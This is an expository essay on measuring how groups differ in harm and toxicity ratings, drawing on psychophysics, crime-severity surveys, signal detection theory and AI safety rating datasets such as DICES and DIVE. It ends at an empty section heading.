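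*Water temperature and biological sex influence cold pressor pain in healthy adults* reports that men kept a hand in water at 1°C or 3°C for about 38 seconds longer than women. At 6°C the difference wasn't significant. About half the men reached the test's three-minute limit, so the real gap may be larger. Men's and women's ratings of pain intensity did not differ significantly at any temperature. If harm ratings behave similarly, two groups could give an image the same severity score and still disagree about whether to allow it, and a developer who asked only how harmful the image is would miss that disagreement.

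Social expectations may explain some of the sex difference. *Altering gender role expectations* (2003) found that, among 120 students, women had lower thresholds and tolerance than men in the cold-pressor test. When the researchers told participants that the typical man or woman lasts 30 seconds, these differences disappeared, as did those in pain ratings. However, *Robustness of the cold pressor test* found that instructions about how much pain to expect had no effect, though tolerance differed by geographic location. *The impact of gender of the examiner on orofacial pain perception* found that women had lower thresholds and tolerance than men with both male and female examiners.

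*Disentangling sex-specific mechanisms in neuropathic and nociplastic chronic pain* reports that women's pupils widen more than men's in response to pain and that their skin conductance rises more, but nobody knows whether these reactions cause women's greater distress or result from it.

Signal detection theory can help with part of this dispute. Clark, Janal and colleagues use it to split the pain threshold into how well a person distinguishes stimuli of different strengths and how readily they report pain. Morphine, for instance, makes people worse at distinguishing stimuli. If we know only that two groups have different thresholds, either component could be the cause.

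### The Müller-Lyer illusion

Pain tests involve endurance and pride, so differences between groups are perhaps unsurprising. A visual illusion seems to test perception more directly. The Müller-Lyer illusion consists of two lines of equal length, one with arrowheads at its ends and the other with the arrowheads reversed. To most Western viewers, the line with the reversed arrowheads looks longer.

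In the classic cross-cultural study, as the website Cognition and Culture describes it, people adjusted one line until the two looked equal, and the size of the adjustment measured the strength of the illusion. Europeans and Americans were the most susceptible, and hunter-gatherers from the Kalahari were among the least. Henrich and colleagues used this result prominently in their case against relying on WEIRD samples. They reported that American undergraduates needed one line to be about a fifth longer before the two looked equal, while the Kalahari group saw almost no illusion. According to Scientific American's *Why a Classic Psychology Theory about Vision Has Fallen Apart*, the usual explanation was that growing up among rectangular rooms and right angles trains the visual system to misread such figures.

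Amir and Firestone (2025), in *Is visual perception WEIRD?*, reject this explanation. They point out that some animals are susceptible to the illusion, as are people who were blind until just before they saw it, and that it also works without straight lines and by touch. These findings fit poorly with the idea that people learn the illusion from carpentry. They also consider the old cross-cultural data inconsistent and confounded. Their case is strong against carpentry as the origin of the illusion but weaker against any cultural effect on its strength, because an illusion that everyone has could still be stronger in some places.

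Newer experiments with other figures suggest that culture has some effect. Researchers compared people in British and American cities, a growing Namibian town and rural Namibian villages, and found large differences, including in effects that psychologists had assumed to be universal.

Like μ, the method of adjustment can't separate perception from response habits. Someone who works out what the experimenter wants, or stops adjusting sooner, will appear to see the illusion differently. The Müller-Lyer results are therefore a poor basis for arguing that harm judgements must differ between societies because even vision does, or for assuming that harm judgements are the same everywhere.

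### Crimes in order of seriousness

Research on the seriousness of crimes is closer to harm rating, because people judge descriptions of what somebody did. In *The Measurement of Delinquency* (1964), Sellin and Wolfgang wanted to weight offences so that an index of delinquency would count a robbery as more than a petty theft. They asked judges, police officers and university students in Pennsylvania to score descriptions of offences. The groups' average scores rose and fell together across offences, and Sellin and Wolfgang took this as evidence of broad social agreement. But two of the three groups worked in law enforcement or the courts, and the third was young and educated, so the study provided little evidence about everybody else.

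The National Survey of Crime Severity tested the idea on a much wider pool. In 1977, interviewers asked roughly 60,000 American adults to score offences from a list of 204. Wolfgang, Figlio and colleagues published the results in 1985. After rescaling, the average scores ran from 0.2 for a child skipping school to 72.1 for a bombing that killed 20 people.

The groups ranked the crimes in a broadly similar order but scored them differently. Crime victims gave higher scores than other people, as white respondents generally did compared with Black respondents. Older people scored some thefts higher than younger people did, while men's and women's scores hardly differed. A pool of crime victims would therefore have set a stricter limit than a pool of other people if both had used the same cut-off score.

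People easily agree on the order when the list runs from truancy to mass murder. Developers mostly need ratings of items that are close in severity, and the survey's overall pattern provides much less information about those.

The levels are also hard to interpret, because the interviewers told everyone that the theft of a parked bicycle counted as 10. If one group finds every offence, including bicycle theft, twice as serious as another group does, the survey would show no difference between them. Both groups would give a score of 30 to a robbery they considered three times as bad as the theft. A group that gives low scores to other crimes may also just take bicycle theft more seriously. A reference item makes people's numbers easier to compare, but it can hide the difference in tolerance that a developer is looking for. The survey also never asked which offences were acceptable, so even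 a perfect severity scale would not have shown where to set a limit.

### Thresholds move with the mix of items

Thresholds can also shift within a single session. Levari and colleagues, in *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment* (2018), showed people a long series of dots, from very purple to very blue, and asked whether each one was blue. When the share of blue dots fell from half to 6% for some participants, they began to call dots blue that they had earlier called purple. They did so even when the researchers warned them that blue dots would become rarer, or paid them to be consistent. When blue dots became more common, the shift went the other way.

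The same thing happened with judgements closer to harm rating. As threatening faces became rarer, participants saw more of the ambiguous faces as threatening. As unethical research proposals became rarer, they rejected more of the ambiguous ones.

Signal detection theory implies that a rater who wants to make as few errors as possible should do the opposite. When harmful items are rare, a borderline item is more likely to be harmless, so the rater should demand more evidence. If both errors are equally bad, the best criterion is

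c = ln[(1 − φ) / φ] / d′

where φ is the share of items that are harmful and ln is the natural logarithm. For Ana, with d′ = 2, the best c is 0 when half the items are harmful and about 1.4 when 6% are. Levari's participants in effect moved their criterion down when their targets became rare.

Levari's experiments suggest that raters who have just seen hundreds of vile red-team images will pass images they would flag among ordinary ones. If so, a threshold based on their ratings will be too lax for everyday use. The same effect could make moderators stricter as a filter improves, because they would see fewer bad posts. The effect could also be mistaken for a cultural difference. In CulturalFrames, a culture whose raters happened to see fewer offensive images might have rated the ambiguous ones more harshly for that reason alone. Giving all groups the same mix of items in random order rules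 out this explanation.

### From heat to harm

Sensory research is mainly useful here for its method. A rater's verdict depends on both an impression and a criterion, and researchers can estimate the two separately if they collect the right data. Mishra and colleagues' measures of how strongly raters' scores respond to severity serve a related purpose for harm scales. The sizes of the group differences do not carry over. A gap of 0.90 in pain tolerance doesn't predict whether groups differ in their tolerance for insults, or in which direction. People in a cold-pressor test bear the pain themselves and can end it, while raters often judge harm to somebody else.

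Researchers can also measure the temperature of water independently of who puts a hand in it, but they have no such measure for the severity of a joke. They usually estimate it from ratings, which already reflect the raters' tolerance. Pain is an intermediate case. *Towards an Objective Psychophysics of Pain* notes that researchers can find the limits of most senses by objective methods, whereas the usual measures of pain depend on a report that nobody can contest. Harm ratings have a further problem, since two people may disagree about what makes a joke bad as well as how bad it is. If one group objects mainly to blasphemy and another mainly to racism, no shift in the criterion will make their verdicts match.

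### Signal detection at Facebook

Signal detection theory works best when an answer key exists, as it does for policy raters. *Fairness On The Ground* (Bakalar, Barreto and colleagues, 2021) describes how a team at Facebook used it to look for bias among content reviewers. In the paper's example, reviewers judge whether posts break a rule against bullying, and an expert in the rule judges some of the same posts to provide the correct answers. The team can then calculate reviewers' hits and false alarms separately for posts that affect different groups, such as posts by authors from group A and group B.

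Comparing these error rates directly would be misleading, in Bakalar and colleagues' view, because they depend heavily on easy cases. A group that posts "Happy birthday!" a lot will have a low false alarm rate however harshly reviewers treat its borderline posts. The team instead works out how much worse reviewers seem to consider a missed violation than a wrongful removal. With φ as the share of posts that break the rule, the formula for this cost ratio simplifies to

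cost ratio = [(1 − φ) / φ] × e^(−c × d′)

Suppose Ana reviews posts by both groups with the same hit and false-alarm rates as before, so that c is 0 for each. If 20% of group A's posts break the rule, the cost ratio is 0.8/0.2, or 4. If 10% of group B's posts do, the ratio is 0.9/0.1, or 9. Although her error rates are identical, she removes a post from group B if it has at least a 10% chance of breaking the rule, but a post from group A only if it has at least a 20% chance. Bakalar and colleagues argue that if errors are equally costly for both groups, the probability at the cut-off should be the same for both.

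That principle minimises the total harm from errors. But if Ana's impressions mean the same thing for both groups, she would have to remove some of group A's posts while keeping equally suspicious posts by group B, just because group A breaks the rule more often. Many people would call that unfair. Bakalar and colleagues allow different thresholds, but only where someone has openly decided that errors harm one group more.

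Bakalar and colleagues also acknowledge that the method gives wrong estimates if posts fall into three types: obvious violations, obviously harmless posts and ambiguous ones. Most social media seems to fit that description. A low d′ is also ambiguous, because reviewers may be facing hard cases or may not care enough about a group to look closely. The paper explains the procedure but reports no results for Facebook's reviewers, so it provides no evidence of how large such biases are.

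The comparison is between groups that the content affects, not groups of raters. A developer could adapt it by having raters from different groups judge the same posts. If 10% of those posts break the rule, Ana and Caro both have a cost ratio of 9, while Ben's is about 24. The developer would learn that Ben is stricter and Caro is less accurate.

However, this adaptation needs an answer key, and personal views don't have one. If Ana's group supplies the key, Caro's low d′ may mean only that her group finds different things harmful. She could be just as careful and consistent as Ana and still look undiscerning.

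## Measure how far harm ratings differ between groups

Researchers can compare groups of raters even without an answer key, but comparing each group's average rating can mislead. If ten raters from group A and ten from group B each rate the same 100 images from 0 to 4, the 2,000 ratings come from only 20 people, so one unusually strict person can make a whole group look strict.

### The multilevel model

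A multilevel model deals with this problem by splitting every rating into parts:

rating = overall average + group effect + rater effect + item effect + error

Suppose the overall average rating is 1.5. Dana's group rates 0.2 above that average, Dana rates 0.6 above her group, and one image gets ratings 1.0 higher than the typical image. The model predicts that Dana will give this image 3.3. If she gives it 3, the error is −0.3.

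The model also estimates how much raters vary within a group, so the gap between groups can be compared with that variation. Suppose single ratings have a standard deviation of 1 and rater effects have a standard deviation of 0.5. Treating the 2,000 ratings as independent would give a standard error of about 0.04 for the gap between A and B, and a gap of 0.2 would look conclusive. But with only ten people in each group, the standard error is about 0.22, so the gap could easily be due to chance. The item effect similarly accounts for differences between images when the groups see different ones, provided that both groups rate enough of the same images.

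Researchers test whether groups matter by fitting the model with and without group effects. They check whether including the effects improves the fit by more than chance would, and how much it reduces the unexplained variation between raters. If this "rater variance" falls by 5%, about 95% of the original variation is between people in the same group.

In its simple form, the model gives each group a single shift that applies to every item. If group A is stricter than group B about blasphemy but laxer about slurs, the two differences can cancel out, leaving no estimated difference between the groups. Researchers can let the group effect vary by type of item, but they need more data to estimate it.

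### The group association index

Prabhakaran, Homan and colleagues (2024), in *GRASP*, propose a measure that can pick up such differences:

group association index = agreement inside the group / agreement between the group and everyone else

Agreement is 0 at chance level and 1 if everybody always agrees. An index above 1 means members agree with one another more than with outsiders, and an index below 1 means the opposite. To test whether a value could be due to chance, the researchers shuffle the demographic labels among the raters many times and count how often the shuffled groups produce a value at least as extreme.

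They tried this on DICES-350, a dataset of 350 conversations in which people attempted to provoke a chatbot into unsafe replies (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023, *DICES Dataset*). All 123 US-based raters judged every conversation, and the researchers then excluded 19 raters for careless work. Agreement among white men was 0.218, and their agreement with everyone else was 0.173, which gives an index of 1.26. For Asian women, the figures were 0.073 and 0.134, which gives an index of 0.54.

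The index has no direction, so we can't tell from the 1.26 whether white men were strict or lenient. Their ratings were more lenient than the whole pool's, with "safe" chosen over "unsafe" by nearly three to one, compared with about two to one overall. But the pool included only nine white men and nine Asian women, too few to describe either group in the US population.

Because the index is a ratio, it can also be large when agreement is poor both within a group and with other raters. D3 is a dataset of social media comments that raters in 21 countries judged for offensiveness. Its raters over 50 from the "Sinosphere" region had an index of 2.2, but their agreement was only 0.137 with one another and 0.061 with everyone else.

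### Average differences

Kumar, Kelley and colleagues (2021) ran the largest study, *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives*. They had 17,280 American crowd workers rate comments from Twitter, Reddit and 4chan in batches of 20, with five raters per comment. They counted a comment as toxic for a rater who chose "moderately toxic" or worse, and estimated how each rater trait changed the odds of such a rating, holding the other traits constant. The last column below converts the odds into percentages for a comment that 30% of the comparison group would flag.

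| Raters | Comparison group | Odds ratio | Share who would flag it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Religion very important to them | Religion not important | 1.84 | 44% |
| LGBTQ+ | Not LGBTQ+ | 1.64 | 41% |
| Have been a target of toxic content | Have not | 1.48 | 39% |
| Advanced degree | High school only | 1.37 | 37% |
| Parents | Not parents | 1.33 | 36% |
| Aged 18–24 | Aged 35–44 | 1.24 | 35% |
| Racial or ethnic minority | Not a minority | 1.13 | 33% |
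| Women | Men | 0.95 (not significant) | 29% |
| Have witnessed toxic content | Have not | 0.78 | 25% |

A developer who balanced a pool only by gender and race would therefore miss the traits that mattered most here. Kumar and colleagues also asked whether each comment should stay online, which measures tolerance more directly than a severity rating does. Thirty per cent of participants would not have removed a single comment, including some who had rated at least one "extremely toxic".

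*Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?* (Goyal, Rosen and colleagues, 2022) found much smaller differences. It compared three pools of Americans: African American raters, LGBTQ raters, and a control pool of people who were neither. Five raters from each pool judged each of 25,500 news comments. The researchers chose two-thirds of the comments because they mentioned one of the two identities. The LGBTQ pool's odds of calling a comment toxic were 1.05 times the control pool's. The African American pool's odds were 1.01 times the control pool's, which was not a significant difference. The differences were larger for threats, where the odds ratios were 1.22 and 1.40.

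The recruiting probably shrank these gaps. Raters had to match the answer key on at least 75% of a set of screening questions, and the recruiting company then picked the highest scorers. The questions avoided ambiguous cases about the two identities, but people whose general idea of toxicity differed from the key were still less likely to be chosen. All the raters were also between 18 and 35.

DIVE, the dataset of AI-generated images, has the most carefully balanced rater pool. Rastogi and colleagues crossed two genders, three age groups and five ethnic groups to get 30 strata, and recruited 23 to 25 people for each. Every rater judged about 50 of the 1,000 images. The researchers report the probability that a rater from one group gives a higher harm score than a rater from another, so 0.5 means no difference. The probability was 0.55 that a woman gave a higher score than a man, and 0.57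 that a Black rater gave a higher score than a white rater. Between the youngest and oldest raters, it was 0.503, a statistically significant but practically negligible difference.

If scores are roughly normally distributed, probabilities of 0.55 and 0.57 correspond to gaps of 0.18 and 0.25 standard deviations. Those probabilities come from asking raters how harmful they themselves found an image. When raters judged how harmful others would find it, the probabilities fell to 0.52 and 0.53. *Just a strange pic* (Wang, Díaz and colleagues, 2025), which analysed the same raters' comments, also found that the difference between the two questions varied across demographic groups. A developer who asks raters only how harmful others would find an image will probably underestimate how much groups differ in their own tolerance.

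Small gaps like these still change some labels. Rastogi and colleagues repeated their simulation of five-rater pools with women and men. In each of the three harm categories, which have 250 to 450 images each, women would probably flag 9 to 14 images that men would pass. Women also flagged most of the images that men flagged, so the difference looks like greater strictness among women rather than just random scatter.

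In *PLURIHARMS*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) had 100 people rate the harmfulness of 150 chatbot prompts from 0 to 100. Features of the prompts, such as whether they involved harm to children, explained 27% of the variation in ratings. Raters' demographic and psychological traits explained 2.3%, or 6.9% when the researchers allowed the traits to interact. Race, religion, income and sexual orientation did not make it into the simpler model.

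Even 2.3% may be an overestimate. The model of raters' traits included an effect for each prompt but not for each rater, so it treated 150 ratings by one person as if they came from 150 people. With 100 raters, ten traits unrelated to harm would still appear, by chance, to explain about a tenth of the differences between raters. If those differences make up a fifth of all the variation, the traits would appear to explain 2% of it. The direction of the effects also varies between studies. In PluriHarms, more educated raters were less likely to see harm, but in Kumar and colleagues' data they were more likely to.

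(The scale may also have hidden some differences, as the bicycle theft did in the crime survey, because both ends had fixed examples: a question about the weather and one about trafficking children.)

### Combinations of traits

Race and gender together can affect harm ratings even when neither has much effect alone. *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues, 2023) pooled all the DICES ratings, over 100,000 judgements by 252 people in the US and India. It used Bayesian multilevel models to estimate the probability that each effect exists and the probability that it is large enough to matter. Ratings didn't clearly differ by race alone. There was an 89% chance that men and women differed, but only a 38% chance that the difference was large.

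The differences were larger when the researchers' model included the interaction between race and gender. South Asian women were substantially less likely than white raters to call a conversation safe. East Asian women, by contrast, were an estimated 53.5% less likely than white men to call one unsafe. A pool that combined both groups as "Asian women" might look average while containing some of the strictest and some of the most lenient raters.

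The age results are unusable as published. According to the text, older raters gave fewer "safe" ratings, but according to the caption of the matching figure, "unsafe" ratings fell with age.

The conversations had a larger effect than any of these traits. Aroyo's team collected the ratings in three phases, and the third used a new set of conversations and only American raters. South Asian raters had a 63% chance of calling a conversation safe in the first phase and an 11% chance in the third. A stable South Asian tolerance for harm can't explain a drop that large, so it must come largely from the different conversations, the different people, or both.

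Screening raters for reliability can also hide differences between groups. Homan and colleagues treated it as one sign of unreliability if a rater disagreed with others unusually often. They inspected suspicious cases by hand before removing anyone, but a careful rater with rare views would still attract suspicion, and removing such people makes groups look more alike.

In DIVE, too, some combinations of traits formed tighter blocs than single traits. The group association index was 1.12 for Black raters and 1.04 for the youngest age group, but about 1.4 for the youngest Black raters. However, no combination of age and gender had a significant index. *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (2025) compares several datasets, including Kumar and colleagues', and reports the weakest demographic signal in DICES-350. The strong interactions that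 Homan and colleagues found therefore need to be confirmed in a larger pool.

### The same group can be stricter and laxer

An average can hide large differences between groups on a single conversation. In one DICES conversation, a person writes "let's look for the lynching tree", and the chatbot cheerfully replies that it will be there when they return. In DICES-350, 70% of the 23 Black raters called this conversation unsafe, compared with 36% of the 25 white raters. Despite this gap of 34 percentage points, the average gap across all conversations could still be close to zero if most of the others have nothing to do with race, or if the gap is reversed on some of them.

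In *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) found that politically conservative raters were less likely than liberals to find anti-Black posts toxic, but more likely to find posts in African American English toxic. Because these differences run in opposite directions, moving the conservatives' scores up or down by a fixed amount could not correct for both.

Goyal and colleagues' pools also disagreed in both directions. The average toxicity scores of a specialised pool and the control pool differed by at least one point on a four-point scale for about 12% of comments, and the specialised pool was stricter in about half of these cases. Some of this disagreement must be noise. If individual ratings of a comment typically vary by about a point, two five-person pools from the *same* population will differ this much on about 11% of comments. The disputed comments mentioned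 the two identities more often (71%, against about 49% of the comments on which the pools agreed exactly), but raters in any group may disagree more about such comments.

A more direct test compares ratings from the people a post targets with ratings from everyone else. For *ModelCitizens*, Suvarna, Chance and colleagues (2025) recruited 828 Americans to judge 6,822 posts about eight groups, including women, Muslims and Jewish people. Software wrote the posts, and most came with an invented conversation around them. For each post, three raters from the targeted group (the in-group) and three from outside it (the out-group) judged how toxic the post would be to that group.

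The two sides disagreed on 27.5% of posts. With three raters on each side, chance alone could produce that much disagreement. If 30% of people in both groups would call a post toxic, majority votes from two such panels would still differ 34% of the time. The direction of the disagreement is better evidence that the groups differ. Out-group raters gave significantly higher toxicity ratings than in-group raters to posts about Black people, LGBTQ+ people and women, but lower ratings to posts about Asians.

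LGBTQ+ raters were clearly stricter than other people in Kumar and colleagues' study, barely stricter in Goyal and colleagues', and more lenient in ModelCitizens. These results may differ because the studies asked about different things. Kumar's raters judged a broad mixture of comments for themselves, while the out-group raters in ModelCitizens had to guess how a post would affect somebody else. People may overestimate how much a post offends a group they don't belong to, even if members of that group have less tolerance for toxic comments in general. A developer therefore can't apply a strictness score for LGBTQ+ raters from one dataset to another.

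### Individuals differ more than groups

Raters' beliefs often predict their ratings much better than their demographics do. In Sap and colleagues' first study, 641 people rated 15 posts, five of them anti-Black. Scores on a questionnaire about racist beliefs correlated at −0.51 with how offensive people found the anti-Black posts, which accounts for about 26% of the variation between raters. Black raters gave these posts an average of 3.85 out of 5 and white raters gave them 3.59. That difference accounts for only about 1% of the variation, partly because just 13% of the raters were Black. In a second study, 173 people rated a much larger set of posts. Racist beliefs still predicted lower ratings of anti-Black posts, though less strongly, and neither race nor gender had a significant effect.

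*Who and What?* (2026) tested a long list of rater characteristics on three splits of a toxicity dataset. Only two affected ratings in all three: whether the rater was fine with seeing the particular post, and whether the rater wanted it removed. This is weaker evidence against demographics than it seems, because wanting a post removed is very close to finding it toxic. Naturally, one predicts the other and leaves little for age or religion to explain. Sap and colleagues' questionnaire has a milder version of the same problem, since it uses views about race to predict judgements of racist posts. Still, earlier findings by Orlikowski and others, which Saakyan and colleagues cite, also favour individual habits over demographics.

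Although demographics predict individual ratings poorly, they matter to developers because a threshold depends on the average of a pool. Individual quirks cancel out in a large pool, but group differences don't. If two groups' ratings differ by 0.2 standard deviations, knowing a person's group barely helps predict that person's rating. With five raters from one group, the average has a standard error of 0.45, more than twice the gap between the groups. With 500 raters, the standard error falls to 0.045, so a pool from the wrong group will reliably give the wrong average.

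### Five per cent of the variance, ten per cent of the items

Saakyan and colleagues fitted the multilevel model to all eight datasets that reported both demographics and geography. They tested demographics (age, gender and, where available, ethnicity) and cultural zones separately. The table shows how much each reduced the rater variance.

| Dataset | Cut from demographics | Cut from cultural zone |
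|---|---|---|
| DIVE | 8.9% | 2.6% |
| CulturalFrames | 4.4% (not significant) | 18.4% |
| PRISM | 2.7% | 1.4% |
| DICES-990 | 7.4% | 7.6% |
| NLPositionality | 10.5% (not significant) | 1.7% (not significant) |
| D3 | 0.8% | 5.2% |
| CREHate | 5.6% | 0.4% (not significant) |
| Severity | 1.6% | 3.3% |
| Average | 5.2% | 5.1% |

Culture also improved the fit in six of the eight datasets after the researchers accounted for demographics. DIVE was one of the exceptions, perhaps because its raters all lived in Britain or the US and their ethnicity already captured much of their background.

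The averages depend heavily on a few datasets. CulturalFrames gave each culture its own images, so its 18.4% may partly reflect differences between the images. Without CulturalFrames, the average cut from cultural zone is 3.2%. The largest cut from demographics, in NLPositionality, could be due to chance.

Yet Saakyan and colleagues also estimate that about 10% of items are "culturally sensitive", meaning unsafe to people from only one part of the cultural map. It may seem odd that a factor which explains a twentieth of the differences between raters could change the verdict on a tenth of the items. But a small share of variance can go with a noticeable shift. For two groups of equal size, the share of rater variance that the groups explain is

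g² / 4

where g is the gap between the groups in standard deviations of the rater effects. A share of 5% implies a gap of 0.45. If differences between raters make up a fifth of all the variation in ratings, that equals 0.2 standard deviations of the ratings themselves, about the size of the gaps in DIVE.

If one group flags 10% of items, its criterion is 1.28 standard deviations above the mean. A group whose criterion is 0.2 standard deviations lower flags everything above 1.08, which is about 14% of items. Group differences explain only 1% of the total variation in ratings (5% of a fifth), but the stricter group flags 40% more items. If a group flags half of borderline items, lowering its criterion by the same amount would raise that to 58%.

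A shift of 0.2 therefore makes an estimate of about 10% believable for borderline material, but doesn't confirm it. The method behind the estimate also needs examining.

### How solid is the 10% estimate?

Saakyan and colleagues divided the Inglehart–Welzel map into four quadrants by pairing secular or traditional values with survival or self-expression values. For each item, they estimated the probability that a majority in each quadrant would call it unsafe. They then multiplied each quadrant's probability by the probabilities that the other three would call the item safe. If the product exceeds 0.5 for exactly one quadrant, the item counts as culturally sensitive.

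In secular, self-expression countries, 11 of 15 raters objected to the post about Uganda, which gives a 0.96 probability that a majority there would object. In secular, survival countries, four of five raters passed it, which gives a 0.89 probability that most people there would pass it. The probability that both are true is the product, 0.86, so the post counts as one on which the two groups disagree.

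The share of such items was 13.9% in DIVE, 13.1% in DICES-990, 11.1% in CREHate and 10.9% in D3. In Severity, it was 3.0%, or two of 66 topics. It was also 11.1% in NLPositionality, but that is only one item out of nine. When the researchers raised the threshold from 0.5 to 0.7, the overall share fell to about 3%.

These percentages are shares of all the items that raters from at least two quadrants judged. Saakyan and colleagues sometimes describe them as the share of *unsafe* items that a narrow pool would miss, but that share would need a different denominator.

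On most of the graded scales, the researchers also counted any rating above "completely safe" as a vote for unsafe, so a person who found an image very slightly harmful counted the same as one who found it extremely harmful. This suits a developer whose main concern is avoiding false negatives, but few products block everything that most people find slightly harmful. A cut-off in the middle of the scale would put different items in dispute, and there could be more or fewer of them.

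Chance is a more serious problem, because a quadrant needed only three votes on an item to be counted. Suppose two quadrants have three raters each and no cultural difference between them. If every rater has a 50% chance of objecting to an item, the method will still label it culturally sensitive 22% of the time. If the chance of objecting is 30%, it will do so 17% of the time. With 25 raters in each quadrant, that 17% drops to about 3%. Items that split people evenly remain a problem even with 25 raters, since one group will often land just above 50% and the other just below.

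But chance can't explain all of the differences between groups. If it did, each quadrant would be the only one to object about equally often. In DICES-990, traditional, survival countries were the only ones to object to 107 conversations, compared with 23 for secular, self-expression countries. The traditional, survival quadrant also accounted for 289 of the 485 sensitive items in D3 and 85 of the 123 in DIVE. So there is probably a real difference, and for many raters in that quadrant, a pool from countries like Britain or Sweden would be too lenient more often than too strict. CREHate had no usable ratings from the quadrant, so it can't confirm the pattern.

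The estimate also applies only to the kind of material in these datasets, such as DIVE's disputed images and the provocative conversations in DICES. Kumar et al. and Li et al. also oversampled borderline items, so their findings have the same limitation. Most of what people post or ask a chatbot is far from borderline. If one in 20 ordinary items were as contentious as those in the datasets, and the 10% estimate held for them, about 0.5% of all items would be culturally sensitive. A service that handled 500 million requests a day, as Perspective did at its peak, would still receive 2.5 million culturally sensitive items a day.

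## Find out why two groups rate the same item differently

A developer who is sure that a gap between two groups is real may still not know what to do about it, because each possible cause calls for a different remedy. In DICES, for example, Black raters were much more likely than white raters to call a conversation about the lynching tree unsafe. Black raters may have less tolerance for jokes about lynching. But some white raters may have missed the reference, assumed that "unsafe" meant physically dangerous, or clicked through without reading.

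| Explanation of the gap | Remedy |
|---|---|
| Lower tolerance | Give each group its proper share, by recruiting or reweighting |
| Knowledge that others lack | Explain the item to everyone, or ask people who understand it |
| Different use of the scale | Calibrate the scores, or ask a yes/no question |
| Different reading of the question | Rewrite the question and collect new ratings |
| Carelessness | Discard the careless ratings |
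| No settled opinion | Offer "unsure" as an answer, and give unstable ratings less weight |

Reweighting clearly suits only the first. Suppose 10% of the target population knows that neo-Nazis use the number 88 as code for "Heil Hitler". In a pool weighted perfectly to match that population, 10% of raters would flag a comment containing only "88", and a majority vote would pass it because most raters wouldn't know the code.

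Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *A Taxonomy of Rater Disagreements*, separate disagreement that shrinks when raters get more context, expertise or time from disagreement that stays the same. This suggests testing for missing knowledge by explaining the reference to a random half of each group and seeing whether the gap closes. The explanation should say what "88" stands for without calling the comment hateful, because that label would tell raters how to rate it.

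The group labels may also be wrong. Zhang and colleagues point out that some crowd workers pretend to live in the US to get better-paid tasks, then misunderstand local terms.

### Response styles

Suppose two raters have the same impressions of four images, ordered from mild to severe, but use the scale differently. One has an extreme response style, favouring the ends of the scale, and scores the images 0, 0, 4 and 4. The other has a middling style and scores them 1, 2, 2 and 3. Both average 2, but with a cut-off of 2.5, the extreme rater's scores would block the third image and the middling rater's would allow it.

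Ratings of mild images show whether a group has less tolerance or an extreme rating style. A group with less tolerance should score most items higher, whereas a group with an extreme style scores severe items higher and mild ones *lower*. To tell the two apart, a developer needs to include clearly harmless and clearly harmful items as well as borderline ones.

One common correction subtracts each rater's average from their scores and divides by the spread of those scores. This removes differences in response style, but it also removes differences in tolerance. Someone who really does find every image one point worse than other people do ends up with the same corrected scores as everyone else.

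Sometimes the scale has too many steps. *Measuring a hate speech spectrum with faceted Rasch item response theory* (2020) describes a dataset in which raters answered ten questions about each comment, on topics from disrespect to genocide. According to *Rating the Raters* (Sachdeva and Boudol, 2026), the dataset's creators merged the genocide question's five answers into two because the steps between them didn't work properly. Sachdeva and Boudol then had nine language models answer the same questions. On the violence question, the models agreed well (0.758, where 1 is perfect) but the steps still came out in the wrong order, so high agreement doesn't show that a scale works.

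### Differential item functioning

Differential item functioning, a term from educational testing, means that students of equal ability have different chances of answering a question correctly depending on their group. *Measuring student understanding in quantum computing* (2026) uses a standard test for this, which estimates each question's difficulty separately for each group, puts the estimates on a common scale, and checks whether they differ.

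In harm ratings, the equivalent is an item that one group rates higher even after the researcher has allowed for that group's general strictness. The hate speech dataset's creators used a formula, the many-facet Rasch model, that makes such a check possible:

log(P_k / P_{k−1}) = θ − δ − α − τ_k

P_k is the probability that a rater picks step k of the scale, and P_{k−1} is the probability of the step below. θ is the comment's hatefulness. The other terms are how much hatefulness the question requires (δ), how much the rater requires (α) and how much extra the step requires (τ_k). Researchers call α "severity", although a rater with a high α flags less. Raising α by 0.5 multiplies the odds of the higher step by about 0.61.

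A group is generally strict if its members have a low α on every comment. If they need less evidence only for certain comments, those comments function differently for them. Sachdeva, Barreto and colleagues (2022), in *Assessing Annotator Identity Sensitivity via Item Response Theory*, looked for such differences in the same dataset of about 50,000 comments and 10,000 raters. At equal estimated hatefulness, raters were more likely to see elements of hate speech in comments that targeted their own racial group. ModelCitizens, which asked a different question, suggested the opposite for posts about Black people.

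The test can show that two groups rate an item differently, but not why. Black raters might recognise insults that other raters miss, or they might recognise the same insults and tolerate them less.

The model also assumes that all raters share one underlying ranking of hatefulness. Mishra and colleagues object that such models treat real disagreement as error. The dataset's creators used measures of fit to the model, among other indicators, to remove raters who seemed to have given poor labels. Like the screening in DICES, this risks removing careful raters who disagree with the rest.

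### Anchoring vignettes

Survey researchers have a similar problem when they compare countries. *A Hard Test of Individual Heterogeneity in Response Scale Usage* gives the example of an economy that seems moderate to a Yemeni but may look like destitution to a Kuwaiti. King, Murray and colleagues (2004) proposed anchoring vignettes as a solution in *Enhancing the Validity and Cross-cultural Comparability of Measurement in Survey Research*. Everyone rates the same few cases on the same scale as the real question. King and colleagues reason that because the cases don't change, differences in the ratings must come from how people use the scale.

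Suppose three raters score two anchors, a mild insult and a violent threat, and then a new image:

| Rater | Mild insult | Violent threat | New image | Position of the image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emil | 1 | 3 | 2 | Between the anchors |
| Fay | 2 | 4 | 3 | Between the anchors |
| Gus | 1 | 3 | 3 | Level with the threat |

Fay gives the image a higher score than Emil does, but both place it between the insult and the threat. Gus gives it the same score as Fay but thinks it is as bad as the threat. A developer can number the five possible positions from 1 (below the insult) to 5 (above the threat) and compare those positions instead of the raw scores. Emil's and Fay's ratings then become 3, and Gus's becomes 4.

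Anchoring vignettes work only if everyone perceives each vignette the same way and each person uses the scale for the vignettes as they do for the real question. *Promises and Pitfalls of Anchoring Vignettes in Health Survey Research* (2015) warns that researchers have never formally tested many vignettes against these assumptions.

The first assumption is especially doubtful for harm ratings. If Fay really finds both the insult and the threat worse than Emil does, the correction erases her lower tolerance, just as the bicycle theft could hide differences in the crime survey. Anchors can therefore show whether groups rank an item differently against fixed cases, but not how much each group will tolerate. To learn that, a developer should also ask raters whether the system should allow the image. If Emil would allow it and Fay wouldn't, they probably differ in tolerance, however they use the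 numbers.

### Responsive to whose severity?

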